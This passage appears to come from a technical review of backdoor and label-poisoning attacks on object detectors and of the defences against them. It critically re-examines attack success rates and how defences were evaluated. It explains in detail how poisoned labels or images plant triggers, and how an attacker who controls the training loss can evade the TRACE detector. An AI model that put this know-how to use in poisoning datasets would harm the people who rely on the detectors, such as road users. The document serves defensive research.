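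With 4% of the training annotations poisoned, the reported attack success rate (ASR) against YOLOv9m was 96.4%. Larger networks needed fewer poisoned examples. At the lowest poisoning ratio, 1% of the eligible cars, the ASR was 31.3% for the smallest YOLOv10 and 87.3% for the medium one.

Shahzad and colleagues count successes in a way that favours the attack. They include only predictions with an IoU of at least 0.6 with a shrunken box. Among these, a prediction counts as a success if its height is closer to the shrunken height than to the original one. Suppose the trigger has no effect and the detector correctly draws the box of a car 10 metres away. The prediction has an IoU of 0.44 with the shrunken label, so it is excluded instead of counting as a failed attack. By the formula above, this happens to cars within about 17 metres, where a collision warning is most urgent.

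The distance estimates are better evidence, because they cover all 1,701 poisoned cars in the test set. The average error rose from 1.67 metres to as much as 5.51 metres. The largest error seems to come from a YOLOv9m trained with half of the eligible cars poisoned, but with only 10 to 20% poisoned, the error was still about 5 metres.

Shahzad and colleagues also report that AP barely changes on images with triggers if the poisoning ratio is high enough, but they scored these images against the shrunken labels. Against the correct labels, the shrunken box of a car 10 metres away would count as a miss even at the usual IoU threshold of 0.5.

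### Editing only the labels

An annotation contractor who cannot alter the images needs a trigger that is already in them. In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) used people holding an umbrella overhead, whom they found in 1,779 of COCO's 118,287 training images. They relabeled these people as "stop sign" or deleted their boxes, without changing the images.

In YOLOv3, the changed class gives the classification loss a wrong target, and the deleted box gives the objectness loss a wrong target, which trains the model to output a low object score. YOLOv8 has no objectness output, so a deleted box sets every class target to 0. Zhao and colleagues say their attack also ties the box loss to the position of the two objects. It is hard to see how the label changes would do this, because a relabelled person keeps the same coordinates and a deleted one has no box loss.

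They filmed nine videos to test the attack. In six of them, the umbrella stayed overhead while the light, distance or viewing angle changed, and the attack success rate averaged between 98.8% and 99.7%, depending on the detector and the attack's goal. In the other three, the umbrella moved in and out of position. The success rate averaged 95.4 to 98.0%, and the attack was triggered in 0.5 to 3.9% of the frames where it should not have been. Average precision on clean images fell by less than one point.

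When Zhao and colleagues deleted the training labels for person and umbrella together, YOLOv3 detected neither object in 95.4% of frames.

These figures are high for an attack that affects 1.5% of the images. But neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so 17,100 frames of a few people and umbrellas amount to far fewer independent tests. Zhao and colleagues also don't report how often the detector detected someone as both a stop sign and a person.

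### Editing only the images

In *Attacking by Aligning*, Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023) instead left every annotation unchanged. They added the trigger to patches of background, where the target object score is already 0, so the loss rewards a low score wherever the trigger appears. When the trigger later appears on a dog, it lowers the dog's score. To make the detector report objects that weren't there, they put the trigger on real hair dryers in the training images, so the loss rewarded a high "hair dryer" score for the trigger.

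| Attack with untouched annotations | YOLOv3 | YOLOv8 | Faster R-CNN | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object gone (ASR) | 93.5% | 85.9% | 77.0% | 50.7% |
| Invented hair dryer (ASR) | 99.1% | 96.3% | 91.9% | 94.2% |

The invented hair dryers required changes to only 0.16% of the images. To make objects disappear, Cheng and colleagues altered 10% of the images for the two YOLO detectors and all of them for Faster R-CNN and DETR. Every label is correct, so a reviewer who compares labels with images would find no errors.

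When Dunnett and colleagues repeated the disappearance attack, the attack success rate was only 33.4% on FCOS, 38.2% on Faster R-CNN and 32.2% on DINO. Much of the difference comes from the size of the trigger, which they scaled to each object. When the trigger was the same size in training and testing, the success rate on Faster R-CNN was 61.8%. Cheng and colleagues had also tested only objects at least five times as wide and high as the trigger.

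### One object under two classes

A detector can report the same object twice under different classes. If an attacker relabels dogs that carry a trigger as "person", and the trained detector later reports both a person and a dog in the same place, the attack counts as a success in the attack success rate (ASR). Dunnett and colleagues therefore added the true detection rate (TDR), the share of objects with a trigger that the detector still reports under their correct class. Complete misclassification requires both a high ASR and a low TDR.

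The table shows their results for Chan and colleagues' attack on single objects. The traffic signs come from Mapillary, a collection of street photographs. The figures are averages over several fixed trigger positions.

| Detector | COCO: ASR | COCO: TDR | Traffic signs: ASR | Traffic signs: TDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 99.45% | 75.94% | 93.3% | 34.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 99.48% | 44.74% | 95.7% | 85.7% |
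| DINO | 99.26% | 58.34% | 94.1% | 5.8% |
| YOLOv5 | not tested | not tested | 96.6% | 3.1% |

On COCO, FCOS detected nearly every object as the attacker's class, and also detected about three quarters of them as their correct class. The practical effect depends on the program that uses the detections. For example, a car that brakes for anything it detects as a person would still brake for a person it also detects as a traffic cone.

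The definitions of ASR and TDR in *BadDet+* set an IoU threshold but no score threshold. If the evaluation accepts weak detections, a dog detected with a score of 0.1 still counts as detected, though a user with a threshold of 0.5 would not see it. Chan and colleagues required a score above 0.5 in their original tests. This difference could explain part of the high TDR and low disappearance rates.

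Chan and colleagues also checked whether objects kept their true classes, by scoring the images with triggers against the true labels. This AP should be low only if the true classes have mostly disappeared. In the attack on single objects, Faster R-CNN's AP on COCO was 36.1 on clean images and 5.3 on images with triggers. On PASCAL VOC, the corresponding figures were 67.2 and 29.1, so many objects there probably kept their true class. The trigger's size may partly explain the low figure for COCO, because it was 29 pixels wide and could cover most of a small object.

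### Many predictions for one object

FCOS can train about 100 grid points on a medium-sized object, while the final layer of a DETR-type detector matches one prediction to it. An object counts as misclassified if at least one prediction has the target class, but as gone only if no prediction has the true class.

Suppose each prediction on a poisoned object drops the true class with 99% probability, independently of the others. With a single prediction, the object keeps its true class 1% of the time. With 100 predictions, all of them drop it 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time, so the object keeps its true class 63% of the time. Predictions on the same object are not independent, so the real gap between the two cases would be smaller. Non-maximum suppression does not remove the remaining true-class predictions, because it usually works within each class, so a "person" box does not delete a "dog" box.

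Dunnett and colleagues explain their results in a similar way. They argue that when only one prediction is matched to an object, the classification loss concentrates on it, but when many are matched, the loss spreads over all of them and suppressing any one has little effect.

This agrees with the disappearance results on COCO, where DINO lost 97% of the objects and the other two detectors lost 29 to 44%. But it doesn't explain why DINO's TDR after misclassification is higher than Faster R-CNN's (58% against 45%). It also doesn't fit YOLOv5, which Dunnett and colleagues describe as matching one prediction to each object, because YOLOv5's standard code trains several predictions per object, from neighbouring grid cells.

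The shape of the loss is another possible explanation. If a prediction still gives the true class a score of 0.1 and the target is 0, binary cross-entropy has a slope of 0.10, while focal loss with γ = 2 has a slope of 0.003. Focal loss therefore almost stops suppressing the true class while a weak detection remains. On COCO, the two detectors with focal loss, FCOS and DINO, have the highest TDR. On traffic signs, however, Faster R-CNN, which uses ordinary cross-entropy, has by far the highest TDR.

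The amount of poison also differs between the attacks. The repeat of Chan and colleagues' attack altered one object per poisoned image, whereas the original altered every eligible object. COCO averages 7.7 objects per image, so altering one object in 30% of its images poisons only about 4% of all objects. The disappearance attack altered several objects per image. This difference might explain why DINO dropped the true class of 97% of objects after deletions but of only 42% after changes of class.

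Dunnett and colleagues also suggest that deletions have a weak effect because the many background predictions dilute the poisoned ones. That is plausible for cross-entropy. But under focal loss, as calculated earlier, a few confident predictions on an unlabelled object can outweigh 100,000 easy background ones, so dilution is a poor explanation for FCOS.

### Is poisoned data alone unreliable?

Dunnett and colleagues conclude from these failures that poisoned data alone is an unreliable way to plant a backdoor in a detector. Their own method adds a penalty to the training loss:

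penalty = Σ −log(1 − σ(z − τ))

The sum covers every prediction that sufficiently overlaps an object with a trigger. z is the raw output for the object's true class, τ is a limit that the attacker chooses, and σ is the sigmoid function. The penalty is 3.05 when z is 3 above τ and 0.05 when z is 3 below it. Because the penalty applies to every such prediction, it suppresses the true class even when many predictions overlap the same object. The ordinary loss then moves the predictions towards the attacker's class or towards background, depending on the edited labels.

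With this penalty, the TDR on COCO was at most 3.2%, the ASR for misclassification at least 97%, and the ASR for disappearance 97 to 98%. But the attacker has to control the training loss, which is possible for a supplier of trained detectors but not for a dataset publisher or an annotation contractor.

The main tables compare the attacks unevenly, because BadDet+ poisoned 50% of the images while the older attacks used the rates from their original papers. Dunnett and colleagues therefore also varied the rates on the traffic signs. Even when they poisoned every eligible image, some duplicate detections remained in FCOS and Faster R-CNN. On FCOS, deleting boxes or setting them to zero size was less effective than BadDet+ at making objects disappear, at every rate they tried. Higher poisoning rates also lowered AP on clean images.

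Other results in the same paper show that poisoning labels alone is not always unreliable. The next table compares this with BadDet+ on traffic signs, again for fixed trigger positions. AP is measured on clean images.

| Attack and detector | Labels alone | AP | BadDet+ | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification, YOLOv5 | ASR 96.6%, TDR 3.1% | 56.3 | ASR 92.0%, TDR 7.5% | 57.8 |
| Misclassification, DINO | ASR 94.1%, TDR 5.8% | 58.1 | ASR 95.7%, TDR 2.0% | 57.0 |
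| Disappearance by deletion, DINO | ASR 94.4% | 56.3 | ASR 97.8% | 53.2 |
| Disappearance by deletion, FCOS | ASR 59.0% | 55.3 | ASR 93.8% | 56.4 |
| Disappearance by deletion, Faster R-CNN | ASR 4.2% | 50.4 | ASR 94.9% | 54.0 |

On YOLOv5, ordinary label poisoning beat BadDet+ on both measures of misclassification. On photographs of real signs with physical triggers, its attack success rate was also higher, at 82% compared with 68% for BadDet+. On DINO, deleting labels worked almost as well as BadDet+ and reduced accuracy on clean images less. In the photographs, however, BadDet+ made DINO miss 85% of the signs, compared with 70% for deleting labels.

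Deleting labels was easier to notice on COCO, where it cut DINO's AP on clean images from 50.4 to 38.0. That drop would worry anyone who knew the detector's usual score. BadDet+ lowered AP less, to 44.4.

The claim therefore holds for making objects disappear from FCOS and Faster R-CNN, and for replacing their true class completely, but it is too broad for DINO and YOLOv5. An attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset cannot know which detector others will train on it, so an attempt to make objects disappear may fail. Someone who labels data for a particular customer may well know the detector. There is least doubt about attacks that invent objects, which the re-evaluation left out on the grounds that existing ones already work well.

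### Lowering accuracy without a trigger

An attacker may just want to make the detector worse. The earlier experiments with random errors give a rough idea of how many labels the attacker would have to corrupt, though the same number of deliberately chosen errors could do more damage.

Deleting the labels of one recognisable group, such as distant pedestrians, takes far fewer edits. The detector learns to ignore that group, while the overall AP may hardly change. A test set with correct labels would reveal the failure if it contained enough distant pedestrians and someone scored them separately. If the same contractor labels the test set, those labels will be missing there too, and a detector that ignores distant pedestrians will lose no AP.

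## Which defences work against poisoned labels?

A repair method from May 2026 used 100 clean images to cut the median success rate of backdoors in traffic-sign detectors from roughly 87% to 4%. It works less well against attacks that make objects disappear. No defence in this section has a reported test against labels that only shrink the boxes.

The choice of defence depends on what the defender can access. A company that trains its own detector has the images and labels. A buyer of a trained detector has the network and perhaps some clean images, while a customer of an online detection service sees only the output.

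### Checking the data before training

A company that holds the training data can audit the labels with tools such as loss inspection and ObjectLab, or use co-teaching to discard the labels with the highest loss. The tests described earlier used random errors or honest mistakes and no triggers, so they are weak evidence of how well these methods work against deliberate poisoning.

These methods may well miss consistent poison, because they flag labels that conflict with what a detector has learned, and poisoned labels stop conflicting once the detector has learned them. In the earlier example, a trigger marks the 5% of dogs labelled "person". Before the network learns the trigger, a poisoned label has a loss of 3.0 and a correct one 0.05. Once the network scores the dogs with the trigger 0.99 for "person", their loss is 0.01, and an audit would rank the poisoned labels among the cleanest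 in the dataset. Training on four fifths of the data and auditing the remaining fifth does not help, because both parts contain the same trigger with the same wrong label.

Small-loss selection could still remove the poisoned examples if it started before the network had learned the trigger. But a patch that always looks the same is easy to learn, so the network may learn it early in training.

A detector trained on other data has not been trained on the trigger, so its predictions would still conflict with the poisoned labels. But a reviewer who confirms such an error may not recognise it as an attack. The umbrella attack described earlier affected 1.5% of COCO's images, so someone who checked 200 random images would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected image. However, an unlabelled person would look like one of the dataset's thousands of oversights. Grouping the suspected errors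 by what is visible nearby might reveal the umbrellas, but this too is untested.

Even a careful audit would miss some poisoned data. The attack by Cheng and colleagues leaves no label errors to find, and ShrinkBox's altered boxes fit distant cars about as well as COCO's original boxes fit small objects.

*AutoDetect* (2025), a method for military object detectors, examines the images instead of the labels. It uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images, and looks for slices of an image that the network rebuilds badly. This method is suited to detecting pasted patches, even if every label is correct. It is unlikely to flag an umbrella, because an umbrella is an ordinary object.

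### Reconstructing the trigger

A buyer with access to the network's weights can search for the trigger. Django (2023) and ODSCAN (2024) paste a patch onto clean images and adjust its pixels step by step until the detector makes the suspected mistake. If a small patch reliably causes the same mistake on many images, the detector probably has a backdoor. Django gives more weight to the boxes that the patch affects most, since a trigger does not affect all predictions equally.

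The search is large because the defender knows neither the trigger nor the attacker's goal. With 80 classes, there are 6,320 ways to turn one class into another. ODSCAN narrows the search by assuming the trigger acts locally and turns one particular class into another. Dunnett and colleagues object that both methods assume a specific victim class, whereas many published attacks work on objects of any class.

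*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ODSCAN on attacks that affect every object in the scene. ODSCAN classified every backdoored detector as clean, even with 100 search steps instead of 30. The paper also notes that ODSCAN searches only for single-colour patches, while some of the triggers tested had patterns such as a chessboard.

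This result is unsurprising because these attacks violate ODSCAN's assumptions. But ODSCAN also did badly in another test that included Chan and colleagues' attacks on single objects. Its average AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUROC is the probability that ODSCAN rates a randomly chosen backdoored detector as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one.

### Disagreement between detector modules

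Module inconsistency analysis, a 2024 method, compares the two stages of Faster R-CNN. The stages disagree if the first gives a region a high object score and the second classifies it as background, and a high average disagreement marks the detector as suspicious. The method does not apply to one-stage detectors. Dunnett and colleagues describe its data needs inconsistently. *BadDet+* says the method uses only clean data, but their later paper on repair says it also needs backdoor data.

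We would expect this method to work best when the attacker changes classes, because a wrong class affects only the second stage's targets in the training loss. Wang and colleagues' results only partly fit this expectation. For an attack that misclassifies every object, the AUROC was 0.91 on PASCAL VOC but 0.40 on COCO.

For an attack that fills the scene with false detections, the AUROC was 0.00 on both datasets. Every backdoored detector thus had a lower disagreement score than every clean one, the reverse of the order the defence relies on. A defender who does not know the attack cannot tell whether a high or a low score indicates a backdoor.

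### Counting predictions before suppression

Wang and colleagues' own method, DistScan, needs no weights and no knowledge of the trigger. The defender must have a few clean images, the number of training annotations in each class, and the detector's predictions before non-maximum suppression. The method works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the clean images and keep all predictions with a score of at least 0.0005.
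2. Count these predictions by class and convert the counts to shares, P.
3. Convert the class counts of the training annotations to shares, R.
4. Flag the detector if the Jensen-Shannon divergence between P and R exceeds a threshold.

With M as the average of P and R, the divergence is:

JS(P, R) = ½ · Σ P · log(P/M) + ½ · Σ R · log(R/M)

It is 0 when the shares are identical. If the annotations are 50% people, 30% cars and 20% dogs, and the predictions are 70%, 18% and 12%, it is 0.021.

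The idea is that poisoned training also changes the detector's predictions on clean images. For example, attacks that make the detector label objects as a target class raise that class's share of predictions, and attacks that make it miss a class lower that class's share. Most of these predictions have scores far below the threshold a user would set, so ordinary use would not reveal the shift.

DistScan classified 97.0% of detectors correctly, averaged over three scene-wide attacks, two datasets and two types of detector. Wang and colleagues chose each threshold to give the best accuracy on the same detectors, which favours the method, but the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, was also high (0.91 to 1.00). False alarms were rare, but each combination had only 18 clean detectors, and even zero false alarms out of 18 is compatible with a true rate of up to 15%.

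The backdoors in this test were also unusually strong, because Wang and colleagues kept only detectors whose AP at an IoU of 0.5 fell below 0.05 on images with triggers. When they added the single-object attacks and two more detectors, YOLOv8 and DETR, the average AUROC for the new cases was 0.87.

DistScan's accuracy on Faster R-CNN depends heavily on its settings. Using whole images instead of cropped objects lowered accuracy on PASCAL VOC from 96.3% to 67.6%. On COCO, raising the score threshold from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered it from 95.4% to 67.6%. The clean detectors in the main test differed only in training settings such as the learning rate, not in label quality. Accidental labelling errors could also shift a detector's predictions, so DistScan might flag a detector that nobody attacked.

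### Repairing a detector with altered images

The simplest repair is to continue training on clean images. In BadDet+, Dunnett and colleagues tried this with 50 and 100 images of traffic signs, and most attacks that make objects disappear still succeeded more than 40% of the time. A backdoored detector already has a low loss on clean images, so training on them does little to change its response to a trigger they don't contain.

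Their repair method from May 2026 therefore creates substitutes for the trigger. The defender must hold the detector's weights and a small clean dataset, but needs neither an example of the attack nor the attacker's goal. For each image, the program does the following:

1. It picks an object that the detector already finds correctly, favouring those with high confidence.
2. It changes the pixels inside that object's box by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, in 30 steps, so that the detector tends to misclassify or miss the object.
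3. It finds the predictions matched to the object in the altered image.
4. It trains the detector on the original and altered images with the correct labels, and adds a separate loss for the matched predictions.

The method assumes that a backdoored network has shortcuts from certain features to the attacker's result, and that the small changes in step 2 will often exploit them. This may not hold, and some changes will exploit ordinary weaknesses in the detector instead.

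Dunnett and colleagues tested two ways of altering the object. The first raises the classification loss of the matched predictions. The second works towards two separate goals, using the function softplus(t) = log(1 + eᵗ):

misclassification = softplus(τ − s_other)

disappearance = softplus(s_max − τ)

Here τ is the score threshold for reporting an object, s_other is the highest score of any wrong class, and s_max is the highest score of any class. The program minimises a weighted average of the two values and gives more weight to the goal that is closer to success. The weighting is mild because scores lie between 0 and 1, so the two values never differ by more than 1 and the formula gives neither goal more than 73% of the weight. An extra term for misclassification favours a single wrong class over several weak ones.

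In step 4, the separate loss raises the true class score, s_true, and lowers the strongest wrong one:

repair loss = softplus(τ − s_true) + softplus(s_other − τ)

Suppose a dog in an altered image has scores of 0.2 for "dog" and 0.7 for "person", and the threshold is 0.5. The repair loss is 0.85 + 0.80 = 1.65. If training changes the scores to 0.9 and 0.05, the loss falls to 1.01. The second term penalises the "person" score, because otherwise a detector could learn to detect the dog again and still report a person in the same place.

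The program averages this loss over the matched predictions, multiplies it by a small weight (0.1 for FCOS and DINO, 0.01 for YOLOv5), and adds it to the ordinary losses for both images.

### Why the ordinary loss dilutes the repair

The ordinary loss already includes the correct label for the altered dog, but the many unrelated candidates dilute its effect. Suppose these candidates have a combined gradient nine times as long as the dog's and perpendicular to it. The cosine between the total gradient and the dog's is then 1/√(1 + 9²) = 0.11, where 1 would mean the same direction. A training step would therefore mostly change other parts of the detector's behaviour.

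Dunnett and colleagues prove a lower bound on this cosine for the gradient used to alter the pixels, and the same reasoning applies to the network's weights. Restricting the loss to the matched predictions removes the unrelated part, so the cosine is 1.

Hungarian matching can interfere with the repair in DETR-type detectors. It depends on class scores, which the program is changing, so the prediction matched to an object can switch from one step to the next. DINO recovered much better when the program instead selected every prediction whose IoU with the object was above 0.5.

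### Before and after the repair

The table gives median results on traffic signs and PASCAL VOC, with about 5% of the training images used as clean data (100 images for traffic signs and 500 for VOC). The two altered-image methods include the repair loss. TDR covers only misclassification attacks. "AP kept" is clean AP after the repair as a share of clean AP before it.

| Repair | Signs: ASR | Signs: TDR | Signs: AP kept | VOC: ASR | VOC: TDR | VOC: AP kept |
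|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 72.2% | 35.9% | 105.3% | 94.5% | 9.8% | 98.1% |
| Clean images, sharpness-aware | 65.3% | 42.7% | 93.1% | 94.8% | 15.6% | 99.5% |
| Pruning | 87.0% | 13.2% | 101.8% | 96.7% | 3.1% | 72.1% |
| Altered images, highest loss | 5.9% | 91.2% | 95.0% | 25.4% | 56.5% | 95.3% |
| Altered images, two goals | 3.7% | 86.1% | 90.5% | 16.3% | 67.6% | 90.0% |

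Sharpness-aware training optimizes for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss, and pruning removes parts of the network suspected of contributing to the backdoor.

The comparable attacked detectors in BadDet+ are the best guide to the starting point on traffic signs. Their medians were 87% for ASR, 14% for TDR and about 55 for clean AP. Compared with these medians, the two-goal method would raise TDR to 86% and lower clean AP to about 50.

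A low ASR does not always mean the backdoor is gone. With heavy pruning, ASR fell below 50%, but TDR did not rise and clean AP dropped sharply, so the detector had stopped working. Against disappearance attacks, more pruning raised ASR, because an object that a damaged detector misses also counts as a successful attack.

The next table separates the two attack goals and shows the effect of the repair loss on median ASR.

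| Altered images | Signs: misclassified | Signs: gone | VOC: misclassified | VOC: gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest loss, no repair loss | 3.2% | 10.2% | 31.9% | 36.7% |
| Highest loss, with repair loss | 0.9% | 11.2% | 17.4% | 38.5% |
| Two goals, no repair loss | 23.9% | 13.8% | 64.9% | 36.4% |
| Two goals, with repair loss | 1.4% | 25.1% | 12.6% | 37.9% |

The repair loss greatly reduces misclassification but does not help with disappearance, and on traffic signs it makes the two-goal method worse. On PASCAL VOC, more than a third of the objects with a trigger still disappeared after every version of the repair. Dilution is therefore only part of the explanation. If it were the main obstacle, the repair loss should also reduce disappearance, because objects that disappear need a higher score for their true class too.

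The traffic-sign results do not support using the two-goal version with the repair loss when the attack is unknown, though Dunnett and colleagues recommend it as the most reliable in that case. In these results, the highest-loss version has a lower median ASR for both attack goals, a higher TDR and a higher clean AP. The two-goal version does better only on the pooled median, which includes two misclassification attacks and one disappearance attack.

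The method still works with very little data. With a quarter of the clean images, the two-goal version had an ASR of 10.8% on traffic signs and 26.9% on PASCAL VOC, although TDR on PASCAL VOC fell to 54.3%. On COCO, with 1,000 clean images, the median ASR stayed below 33%. Altering the images takes most of the computing time. Based on the published timings, repairing DINO with 500 images would take about two and a half hours on one H100, a high-end AI processor.

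The repair does not address the most reliable kind of attack, which makes the detector report objects that aren't there. Such an attack puts its trigger on background, but the repair alters only pixels inside an object's box. For the same reason, it may miss triggers that affect objects elsewhere in the scene.

### Testing each image at run time

A customer who sees only a detector's output can alter an incoming image and check how the detections change. Chan and colleagues proposed such a test, Detector Cleanse, alongside their attacks in 2022. It blends features from clean images into each detected object and measures the entropy of the class scores. Blending makes an ordinary object's scores uncertain, while a trigger tends to produce the same class each time. The test can't check an object that an attack has made disappear, because the detector gives it no box.

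Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, object that Detector Cleanse assumes detailed knowledge of the attack. Their method, TRACE, needs only the detector's output and some public images, and it combines two tests:

- **Changing the background.** TRACE blends 30 different backgrounds into the image at low opacity and measures how much each object's confidence varies. Confidence in ordinary objects depends partly on the scene, so very low variance suggests a trigger. Real stop signs also have stable scores, so TRACE excludes objects that closely resemble a reference picture of their class.
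- **Adding an object.** TRACE pastes a stop sign at different places in the image, in 50 rounds. Near a trigger that makes objects disappear, the confidence in the stop sign drops sharply. If the sign covers the trigger, hidden objects may reappear. Large changes therefore suggest a trigger.

The final score is σ(variance from the second test) − σ(variance from the first), where σ is the sigmoid function. A score above 0 means the second variance is larger.

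Zhang and colleagues report a mean F1 of 0.880 and an AUROC of 0.897 across 42 backdoored detectors, although they mention 63 in their conclusion. The averages for individual detector architectures are mostly lower. On COCO, F1 was 0.877 for YOLOv5, 0.843 for Faster R-CNN and 0.801 for DETR.

Detector Cleanse reached an F1 of 0.66 to 0.67 on the same dataset. If half of the test images had triggers, flagging every image would also give an F1 of about 0.67. Its AUROC of 0.63 to 0.66 is slightly better than chance.

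TRACE did worst on a backdoor whose trigger is two ordinary objects appearing together, with F1 between 0.72 and 0.80 on COCO. This is the kind of trigger available to an attacker who can edit only the labels.

False alarms would be a problem in practice because triggers are rare. If precision and recall are both 0.88 on an even mix of clean and triggered images, the method flags 12% of clean images. If only one image in 1,000 had a trigger, the method would raise about 136 false alarms for every trigger it caught.

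The method is also slow, because its 30 backgrounds and 50 rounds add about 80 detector runs per image. A system that processes 30 images per second would need 2.7 seconds for each image unless it did these runs in parallel. Dunnett and colleagues call this prohibitive even if the detection were perfect, and Zhang and colleagues list the extra time as a limitation. The delay may be acceptable for single photographs, but hardly for use in a moving car.

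An attacker who knows about TRACE and controls the training loss can also train the detector to evade it. For the disappearance attack, a moderate penalty lowered TRACE's AUROC to 0.576, while the attack still succeeded 75.2% of the time, compared with 89.3% under the weakest penalty. An attack that works three times out of four and that TRACE can barely detect would be good enough for many attackers, although Zhang and colleagues emphasise the drop in the attack's success rate and call TRACE resistant.

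Abbasi and colleagues describe another approach that removes suspicious regions and fills them in before detection. They consider it effective against patches, but warn that many defences designed for classifiers degrade or fail on detectors.

### Attacks on coordinates

None of these evaluations includes ShrinkBox or any other attack that changes only the box coordinates, so the entries in the following table are inferred from what each defence measures. They assume a car that the detector still reports as a car, with high confidence, but in a box that is too small.

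| Defence | What it measures | Likely response to a shrunken box |
|---|---|---|
| Label audit | Conflict between annotations and predictions | Weak once the detector has learned the smaller boxes |
| Module inconsistency | Disagreement over whether a region holds an object | Little, because both stages still find the car |
| DistScan | Class shares of predictions | Little, because the class stays the same |
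| Repair with altered images | Class scores of matched predictions | Little, because no step searches for shrunken boxes |
| Detector Cleanse and TRACE | Changes in class scores and confidence | Little, because the car keeps its normal score |

The repair method trains with the ordinary box loss on the altered images, so it could restore some boxes by chance. Trigger reconstruction could in principle search for a patch that shrinks boxes, but the defender would have to specify that goal.

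### Certified guarantees

None of the defences above has a certified guarantee, meaning a proof that poisoning below a certain amount cannot change a detector's output. The closest is a limited result by Dunnett and colleagues, who do not claim a general guarantee of robustness. Suppose that after the repair, the true class score is at least γ above the threshold and all other scores are at least γ below it. If scores change by at most L per unit of change in the image, any further image change smaller than γ/L leaves them on the correct side of the threshold. But L is unknown, and the proof assumes that the box and the matching stay the same.

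One way to certify a classifier against poisoned labels is to split the training images among many networks and let them vote. Each poisoned image then affects only one network and can reduce the winner's lead by at most two votes. Detectors can also vote on boxes, but the method looks impractical for them. To withstand poisoning of 1% of COCO's training images, or about 1,183 images, the winner would need a lead of more than 2,366 votes. That would require at least 2,367 networks, each trained on no more than 50 images.
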